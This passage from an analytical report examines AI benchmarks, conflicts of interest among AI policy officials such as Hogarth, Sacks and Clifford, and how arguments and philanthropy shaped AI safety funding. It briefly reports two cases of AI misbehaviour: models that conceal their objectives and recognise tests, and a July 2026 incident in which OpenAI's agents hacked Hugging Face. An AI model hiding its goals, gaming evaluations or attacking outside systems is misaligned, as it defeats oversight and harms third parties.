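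Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that many were meant to measure concepts such as harmlessness but didn't define them clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Benchmarks can also become less reliable as models become more capable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. A good score could then mean either that a model is safe or that it has recognised the test.

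### Safetywashing without lying

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a broader version of the charge when Anthropic revised its policy. She argued that the company had always neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The word "veneer" suggests that the company was never sincere about safety, which is a separate claim and much harder to prove.

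A research team can safetywash by accident. Its members might sincerely care about alignment, choose a popular benchmark, improve the score and never notice that using a bigger model would have raised it too. Their announcement would mislead the public as much as a cynical one. Founders can likewise believe all four premises and be wrong, and a company can break a pledge its leaders intended to keep.

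Proving insincerity would again require evidence of what people privately believed at the time. The closest public evidence is Sutskever's 2016 email about openness, which shows that while OpenAI was still using its openness to recruit, he privately expected that openness to end. Anthropic's public record includes a withdrawn promise, several expensive acts of restraint, and a business plan that depends on the technology its founders warn about. That record is consistent with either cynical founders or sincere ones who needed $900 billion worth of computing.

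## Between commentary, industry and public office

Few officials can judge for themselves whether a lab is as careful as it claims, so governments recruit people who made their names in the industry or by writing about it. The industry also recruits people who have learned how government works.

### What each side wants

A government that appoints a well-known commentator or investor may want expertise, contacts or legitimacy. Britain openly cited the first two in June 2023, when it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, described him as a leading authority who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and praised his "connections across the AI sector". Those connections were useful because AI companies had promised the taskforce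 early or priority access to their models, but no law required them to provide it.

Legitimacy is harder to document because governments don't announce that they are seeking it. When Hogarth was appointed, Britain was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, and he had recently attacked the race to build more powerful AI. His appointment probably made the government look serious to people worried about AI, while his career as an investor reassured companies.

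An appointee can act on their views. Someone who has argued for years that governments should test AI models can start testing them. Office also brings inside information, new contacts and a title they can cite for life. The pay often matters little. For example, David Sacks, the investor who advised the White House on AI, took none.

### Expertise or access

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industry it oversees. Former officials often earn more than other lobbyists, and there are two main explanations. The expertise explanation is that employers pay for their ability and their knowledge of how laws get written. The access explanation is that employers pay for the friends they have in government. The difference matters to the public because a company's rivals can hire or train their own experts, but can't easily get the same hearing from a minister who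 used to work with the company's lobbyist.

Expertise and connections are hard to separate, because an aide who spends ten years working for a senator acquires both. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated them by tracking how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress changed when that member left office. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a former aide knows about tax law, so if clients were paying only for expertise, the aide's revenue should hold steady.

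US lobbying firms had to report their revenue from each client every six months, and the study covered 1998 to 2008. During those years, 88 of the lobbyists lost their connection to a serving senator and 145 lost one to a serving member of the House of Representatives. About half of the politicians' departures were voluntary retirements. The study compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician left, so fixed differences in talent could not explain the result. It also used lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber as a comparison group, in case a change in the party's fortunes had affected all of them.

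Revenue fell by 24% when a senator left office. The median lobbyist's practice brought in $760,000 a year, so the loss was about $182,000 a year. These figures count the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on, so not all of the money was personal income. Revenue had not been declining before the senator left, but it dropped within six months and was still down by 20% three years later. The average effect of losing a House member was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

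Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that lobbyists' losses depended on how powerful their former bosses were. Revenue fell by 36% if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and by 31% if the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee. The fall was 35% for departing House members on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Lobbyists whose former bosses sat on none of the main budget committees had no detectable loss.

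This is strong evidence that clients pay for access. They may also pay for expertise, since about three-quarters of the revenue remained, although some of that may have come from other friendships in Congress. The study did not measure whether clients got the laws they wanted. It covered only congressional aides, and the paper suggests that people who leave government agencies may rely more on expertise. That difference matters for AI because many of the officials whom companies might hire come from technical institutes.

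Official registers may also miss some former officials who work for lobbying firms. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10% to 20% when former congressional officials joined it in related jobs without registering as lobbyists.

### Three people, the same questions

Hogarth and Sacks were investors before they entered government. Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK's AI action plan, went from government work to Anthropic. All three had conflicts of interest in Thompson's sense, whatever their motives.

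| | Ian Hogarth | David Sacks | Matt Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public role | Chair of the UK's AI taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Chair of ARIA, a UK research agency |
| Source of reputation | Investing, an annual report on AI, an essay on its dangers | PayPal, venture capital, a popular podcast | Technology commercialisation, then advising the government |
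| Main interests | Shares in AI companies and a partnership in a venture fund | Stakes in hundreds of technology companies, mostly through his firm | A senior job at Anthropic |
| Response | Sale of shares, with recusal for the rest | Sale of some holdings, with waivers for others | Recusal, then resignation |
| Who checked | The department's top civil servant | The White House's lawyer and the federal ethics office | The department's top civil servant, then a committee of MPs |

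Officials have three main ways to deal with a financial interest. Divestment removes it. Recusal leaves the interest in place but keeps the official out of decisions that affect it. A waiver formally allows the official to take part in those decisions anyway.

### Hogarth sells at the old price

In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times warning of "God-like AI", his name for a superintelligent system that could transform the world without human supervision. He disclosed that he held a small stake in Anthropic, which he thought was in the same race as its competitors. He said he could no longer invest in companies that added to the race, and he called for significant regulation and a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

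Two months later he was chairing the taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The job fitted his reputation fairly well, since he had followed AI research closely for years and knew the people running the companies whose models the taskforce wanted to test.

Hogarth agreed his terms with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged not to gain personally from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in a fifth company, Faculty, although the department had not considered it within scope.

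Shares in private companies can take months to sell, and an official who still owns them could profit from their own decisions in the meantime. The department therefore calculated the sale price of Hogarth's shares as of June 2023, when he became chair. He would receive £100,000 for a holding worth that much in June, even if it was worth £300,000 when he found a buyer. The fixed price would also have protected him from a loss if the value had fallen, so he had no financial reason to try to raise or lower it.

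The arrangement may have cost him a lot of money, since even a small early stake would have grown enormously by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. Nobody could have been confident of that in 2023, so the eventual size of the loss is little evidence of how sincere he was. But it does show why selling matters, because if he had kept the shares, he would have been overseeing tests of Anthropic's models while his own fortune depended more and more on the company.

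Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The terms allowed small passive holdings through a collective fund. He also promised to recuse himself from government purchases involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep the institute's non-public information from his outside businesses. These promises are harder for outsiders to check than a sale, because most conversations between business partners are private.

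The terms did not cover Hogarth's public standing, and it is hard to see how they could have. He was known for warning that AI was dangerous, so it would have been awkward for him if his institute had found little to worry about. His reputation was therefore also a secondary interest under the test suggested earlier, which is what someone would lose by reaching a different conclusion. The best protection was for the institute's scientists to publish test results that others could examine.

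### Sacks and the waivers

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days, then a company founder and venture capitalist. He built a national following as a co-host of the podcast *All-In*, and kept hosting it while he worked at the White House. His reputation was good evidence that he understood start-ups and investors, and weaker evidence that he knew about AI safety, though his White House job covered much more than safety.

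David Sacks sold many of his investments when he took office, including holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count probably overstates the problem, because many software companies had some tie to AI by 2025, and most of them would have gained little from any particular policy.

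US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in many decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency, according to The Lever. It covered "particular matters of general applicability", which roughly means rules for a whole industry rather than decisions about one company. For example, he could help write rules for all cryptocurrency exchanges even if he had money in one of them.

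Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Sacks's remaining private holdings in cryptocurrency companies came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Fortune's editor estimated his net worth at $2 billion. If his investments were worth close to that, 3.8% of them would be about $76 million.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Waivers are routine for part-time advisers, but she objected to how much these allowed.

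*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a New York Times investigation published in late 2025, concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role. Five reporters had gone through hundreds of his investments. Sacks denied the claim and said he had hired a defamation law firm to write to the paper while it was preparing the article. The Times stood by its reporting.

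Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the conflict-of-interest story was false. She said he had followed the rules for part-time officials, and that the Office of Government Ethics had told him to sell some types of AI investment but not others. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said he had addressed potential conflicts and called his insights an invaluable asset. Sacks said on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the ethics office had concluded he had no conflicts.

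The job may well have cost Sacks money, since AI companies were growing fast and he would have missed the gains on what he sold. But he could still profit from what he kept, and his losses don't remove that interest. His claim about the ethics office is harder to accept as he worded it, because an official with no conflict doesn't need a waiver. The office may have decided that his remaining interests were acceptable under the law, which is a narrower conclusion. The Lever pointed out that President Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver. The firing doesn't show that the office judged Sacks wrongly, but it makes the office's approval less reassuring as an independent check.

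In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Fortune editor Shontell (2025) made the best case for appointing Sacks anyway. She recalled a 2018 hearing in which Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. She asked whether readers would rather have AI policy shaped by someone like Hatch or by an investor with more than a decade in technology. She also doubted that a man with $2 billion had gone to Washington mainly to enrich himself. Sacks told her that think-tank intellectuals had little sense of how the industry works or how damaging some of their ideas might be.

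Practical experience is valuable, and Shontell is probably right about Sacks's main motive. But her comparison leaves out investors like Hogarth, who had industry experience and gave up his most relevant shares. Sacks could reply that selling a handful of stakes is much easier than unwinding hundreds, many of them held through a firm with other partners and clients. If so, the government had to weigh his knowledge against an unusually large conflict of interest, and it would have helped to have someone outside the White House make that judgment.

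Sacks could hardly have recused himself from every decision that affected the whole AI industry, because an AI adviser who did so would have had almost nothing to do. In December 2025, for example, Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had helped to shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. The order affected the entire industry, and OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months.

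Sacks's conflicts of interest don't determine whether the order was good policy. He argued that the country needed a single national framework, and many people without AI investments agree with him. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgement did. Criticising that judgement is a fair way to argue against a policy, and the criticism would apply equally if Sacks had sold all his investments.

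Sacks served as a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), these employees have more flexible ethics rules because they are supposed to be temporary, and private companies may even pay them for time spent on government work. In September 2025, Warren and other members of Congress opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025).

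Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his permitted time. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his 130 days had not been consecutive. According to Reuters, he then became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and told Bloomberg that he could make recommendations on a broader range of issues there. He therefore continued to influence policy after leaving the job that had required the waivers.

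### Clifford's two jobs

By 2026, much of Clifford's reputation came from public service. He had worked in technology commercialisation before he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in July 2022. ARIA spends public money on high-risk science, from neurotechnology to climate research. He also advised Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and devised the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million fund for British AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

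On 2 September 2026 he announced he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack, he told followers online that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

Anthropic defended the arrangement the same day. It said that Clifford would recuse himself from matters involving the company, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and the spending within each programme (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

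The part about official approval was true. The science minister later gave Parliament the timeline (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of the job on 31 July and assessed the conflict of interest. In August they agreed on safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would not gain an advantage from ARIA's information.

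Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government that the dual role created "a clear conflict of interest". Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

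Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observed that the facts fit both versions. Clifford could have chosen to leave because he saw that the criticism would continue.

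The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor, and it tightened the safeguards. These had covered decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and now extended to decisions about the wider AI sector that might help the company disproportionately. They also barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic. With Anthropic's public offering only weeks away, they barred any use of the chair's position to support the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight.

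Oddly, Clifford's last two months required stricter safeguards than the open-ended arrangement they replaced. McDonald wrote that he was confident in the new terms but also asked officials to consider strengthening the department's process. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions. A chair with shares in one maker of laboratory equipment can leave the room when that company comes up. At an agency where much of the research involves AI, a chair who works for an AI company might have to leave so often that somebody else would effectively be running the board. Even then, the chair would know what the agency planned to fund. Anthropic pointed out that executives handled programme spending, which was relevant, but a board also sets priorities and oversees those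 executives.

There is no evidence that Clifford misused his position. He told officials about the job a month before the public heard of it, and they approved his plan. The problem was mostly with the approval, which convinced the people who negotiated it but did not hold up after an MP wrote a letter.

### What Anthropic was hiring

The day after Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist", the man who was supposed to champion them against American companies. Access would explain his hiring, but so would expertise, since someone who has written a government's AI plan knows what governments want from AI and where such plans get stuck.

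The study of American lobbyists suggests a way to tell whether Anthropic hired Clifford for access or expertise. If it mainly wanted access, he should become less valuable to it as the people he worked with leave office. Starmer had already left when Anthropic announced the hire, although many civil servants and other contacts presumably remained. The job also covers dozens of governments that Clifford never worked for, where general knowledge should matter more than old friendships. Both points favour expertise, but Anthropic may have wanted access too.

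Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister appointed Hogarth and launched the AI Safety Institute, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, about 14 months after leaving office. He told the committee then responsible for vetting former ministers' jobs that his background in finance and technology, more than his time in office, made him a natural fit.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in the hope of getting the job. The committee was more concerned that people could reasonably see the appointment as offering Anthropic unfair access and influence. It barred him from lobbying the UK government for the company, or contacting it on the company's behalf, for two years after he left office. He also could not use privileged information or advise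 on government contracts. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

A waiting period like this makes sense if political connections lose value quickly, as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found. Sunak's connections had probably lost much of their value already, because his party was out of power. But his ban ran from the day he left office in July 2024, so it had less than a year left when he took the job, and it covered only the British government. Clifford's original plan included no waiting period, since he intended to represent Anthropic to governments while still chairing a public agency in one of the countries his new job covered.

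## How public argument moves funding and talent

A former prime minister can put a company's case to people he already knows, but writing can reach strangers, a few of whom may be rich or looking for a new career. Many people in AI safety believe that a handful of texts built their field, and some believe the same texts helped start the AI race they warned about, though the evidence for either belief is patchy.

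### From a text to a decision

An argument moves money or people in steps. Somebody reads a text, is persuaded by it, and then changes jobs or makes a grant. The grants and recruits create new institutions, which publish more texts. Most readers never reach the last step. If a million people read an essay, 1% change their minds, and 1% of those change careers, the field gains 100 people.

Each step from public argument to a change in funding or careers needs its own evidence. Readership figures measure attention. To show that a text changed beliefs, researchers would have to question people before and after reading it, and ideally give it to a random half of them. To show that the change in belief affected a decision, they could compare people who narrowly won a place on a training course with those who narrowly missed one, or find documents in which a donor gave reasons at the time. If the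 decision was to found an institution, they would also need to know whether someone else would have founded it anyway.

Five or six months after discussing the risks of advanced AI with AI researchers, interviewers asked them whether the conversation had changed their beliefs or their work. About 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, and a personal conversation is probably more persuasive than an article.

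Survey averages also miss most of the money. If one reader in a million is a billionaire who goes on to fund a lab, a survey of ten thousand readers will almost certainly not include that person. The history of this funding therefore depends on a few individuals.

### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis was looking for money to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosted the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

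Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He opened by telling Thiel that the best chess players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces hold the same value. Thiel agreed to see him the next day with his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and eventually invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported, citing The New York Times. It was the first significant investment in DeepMind.

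The conference helped, because few investors in 2010 would have listened to a pitch about AGI. But Hassabis had already decided to build the company and had picked out Thiel a year ahead. Without the conference, he would presumably have looked for another introduction or another backer. The investment was tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars Google paid for DeepMind in 2014. By then the company had software that could teach itself to play Atari games, so Google had a technical reason to buy.

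### *Superintelligence*, Musk and OpenAI

In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival and could be extremely hard to control. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a new nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. OpenAI launched that December with Musk as one of its founders.

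*Superintelligence* probably strengthened a worry about AI that Musk already had. He told CNBC in June 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on AI. The book is more likely to have directly influenced his gift to the Future of Life Institute, because the gift paid for the kind of research the book called for.

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman gave another reason for starting OpenAI, which was to build advanced AI before Google did. But he had praised Bostrom's book on his blog three months earlier, so the book and the wish to beat Google may both have influenced him. The book explained why it mattered who built superintelligence, and Google's purchase of DeepMind made the question urgent.

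### Did the warnings speed up AI?

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, he said that Yudkowsky had got many people, himself included, interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman knew firsthand why he had helped start OpenAI, but he wasn't involved in founding DeepMind. Yudkowsky had also spent years warning that companies like Altman's could kill everyone. Telling a critic like that he started the race is a good retort, whether or not it is true. Altman's "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally because Geoffrey Hinton and others invented much of the technology.

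The rival explanation is that the technology would have attracted the money anyway. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google soon bought their company, Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and the Chinese search company Baidu opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014. All three had commercial reasons to invest that did not depend on Yudkowsky's arguments. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

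This is good evidence that powerful AI did not depend on the warnings, but they could still have made it arrive sooner. DeepMind and OpenAI aimed for AGI when most larger companies did not, and OpenAI was early to bet on very large language models. A funder worried about AI risk gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If these labs brought today's models forward by, say, two years, then the warnings accelerated AI, even though it would have arrived without them. Nobody can measure the actual speedup, and it could be close to zero.

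The effects of fear and excitement are also hard to separate. Anyone who warns that a machine could outwit all of humanity is also saying that it would be enormously powerful, and investors can accept that part while rejecting the advice not to build it. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, but enthusiasts speaking at the same conferences were doing that too.

### How people say they entered the field

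In a 2023 survey, the team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%, then the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Other answers included a partner and the respondent's own curiosity.

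The answers suggest that personal contact matters a great deal, though some of that contact, such as a university group's meetings, may consist of discussing texts. The answers also come from a funder checking its own work. For an earlier survey, Eli Rose and a colleague at the funder focused on people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently, if at all. This is a sensible way to learn which programmes the field's recruits remember, but it can't show what share of people who encounter the arguments join the field, because the sample leaves out those who encountered them and chose other careers.

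A survey's results can depend largely on how it finds its respondents. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, spread one survey as widely as it could. According to a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser later estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Anyone who used that sample to study whether videos bring people into AI safety would overestimate their effect.

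### Where trainees end up

MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A fellow in the summer 2026 programme received 12 weeks of mentoring, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research.

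The best-documented version of the 80% figure comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which surveyed alumni of the first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, a response rate of 46%, 78% described their work as alignment or control research. That is about 56 of roughly 156 alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did such research, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably towards the upper end, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a 2025 survey with 123 respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

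Even a perfect count would not show what MATS caused, because its fellows had chosen to apply to a safety programme and many would have found a way into the field without it. The fairest test would compare applicants who were barely admitted with those who narrowly missed. This should be easier from summer 2026, when MATS began reviewing applications centrally. Previously, each group of mentors made its own choices.

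Some trainees also go on to make AI more capable. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three who chose that description of their work, two of whom were in pretraining at Anthropic, where Coxon later worked. Defenders of such programmes reply that safety is the much smaller field, so each recruit matters more there. If there were, hypothetically, 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group would lower the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But this helps only if the ratio is what matters. If the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, safety researchers have a year less to prepare.

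### The price of a viewer's minute

Videos are easier to study because the platforms count the viewers. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share that people watched. They adjusted the result for the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and its relevance to AI safety, then divided by the cost. If 100,000 people watch 40% of a 20-minute video that cost $10,000, the video gets 800,000 viewer-minutes, or 80 per dollar, before any adjustment.

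The three adjustments are matters of judgement. If each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the final figure could be eight times too high or too low. Abramovitch tried to make one of them less arbitrary by asking about 50 people to name their favourite creator in the field, but that sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The channel Rational Animations came eighth with or without the adjustments, because it spent more than all the others combined. Chen openly stated that his organisation, Manifund, has an interest in the answer because it helps fund AI safety videos.

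The larger problem is that the method measures only attention. A careers charity that makes similar videos guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range within which the same video could be a bargain or a waste of money. Asking viewers a year later what they had done differently would be more useful than counting minutes more precisely.

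### Who pays for safety work

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, in which the head of the programme attributed the increase to rapid technical progress, AI agents that write code, the labs' revenue growth and personal daily use of AI, among other reasons.

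The largest funder attributes much of the recent growth to the technology. Arguments deserve more credit for the first grants. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that about ten years ago people found its interest in AI safety weird. It went ahead because it saw a low probability of something enormous. There were few impressive products then, so its case rested mostly on argument.

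The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much each major funder gives to AI safety. Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The last column lists any known ties between each funder and frontier labs.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Tie to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donors were early investors in Anthropic |
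| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, its donor, led Anthropic's first funding round |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in the same round under an earlier name |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving provided almost three-quarters of the 2025 total, which includes a few smaller funders, and should provide a little over half in 2026. Economists sometimes measure concentration by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the field had the equivalent of slightly fewer than two funders in 2025 and should have between two and three in 2026.

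The field is therefore becoming less concentrated, but about three-quarters of the money expected in 2026 passes through funders with a tie to Anthropic or OpenAI. These ties vary in strength. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and in 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors gave more than $200 million through the organisation that year. That was up to a fifth of the total for all causes, which *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) put at more than $1 billion.

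### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic's public offering could make all of these sums look small. The company and its shareholders have promised shares through three channels, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes in detail:

| Channel | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving |
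| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $23 billion pledged and $53 billion matched, at $95 a share | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders can revoke it, and can't sell some shares for up to a year |

TechCrunch valued the first two channels together at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. A $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

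Very little of this money has reached charities so far. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no annual deadline for passing the money on. We also don't know how much will go to AI safety. The employees' interests include global health and animal welfare, and the early recipients of Anthropic's own gifts included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

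The offering has affected philanthropy mostly through expectations of new money. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding the field now partly so that organisations will be ready to use that money well. Berger said the total from Anthropic and OpenAI could be around $40 billion a year for all causes, assuming the new donors spend 10% of their assets annually. He said he had basically no idea how much would come through his organisation.

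Arguments about AI risk helped persuade people to join Anthropic, and their work helped make its shares valuable. If the money from those shares arrives, it may pay for more research and argument about AI risk.

### How dependence could shape what researchers say

Like technology companies, foundations can influence research through grantees' hopes of renewal, or by selecting people who already agree with them. There is some direct evidence of selection. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, declines some opportunities that its advisers consider outstanding, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but are a poor fit for the foundation. When one foundation supplies most of the money, a group that it finds unsuitable may never open, even if its ideas are good. None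 of this shows that a grantee has changed a finding to please a funder, and no study has tested whether that happens.

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that groups often received 80% of their funding from a single donor, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". More donors may not solve this if they all ask the same people for advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, but that most of it is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage when it is recruiting, but the description fits a field this small.

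The advisers are also working faster. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI is close, but having fewer approvers means fewer people can notice a bad idea or a conflict of interest.

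Coefficient Giving largely accepts the criticism about concentration. It wrote that it held a "concentrated share" of the field's funding, had been slow to expand technical safety research, and wanted other funders to correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give them another dollar. Coefficient Giving sometimes offers formal matching grants for the same reason. These measures are sensible, and a funder interested only in control would be unlikely to recruit competitors, but Coefficient Giving still advises many of the new donors.

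OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to help investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face. Berger said that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, and its grantmakers later recommended more than $70 million over two years. This funding made Redwood less dependent on OpenAI's goodwill than a contractor relying on OpenAI's fees would be. But Redwood's main funder hoped to attract donors from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stakes in the companies' quarrels. That is a fair answer for now, but it will need checking again if Anthropic employees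 become a large share of the donors.

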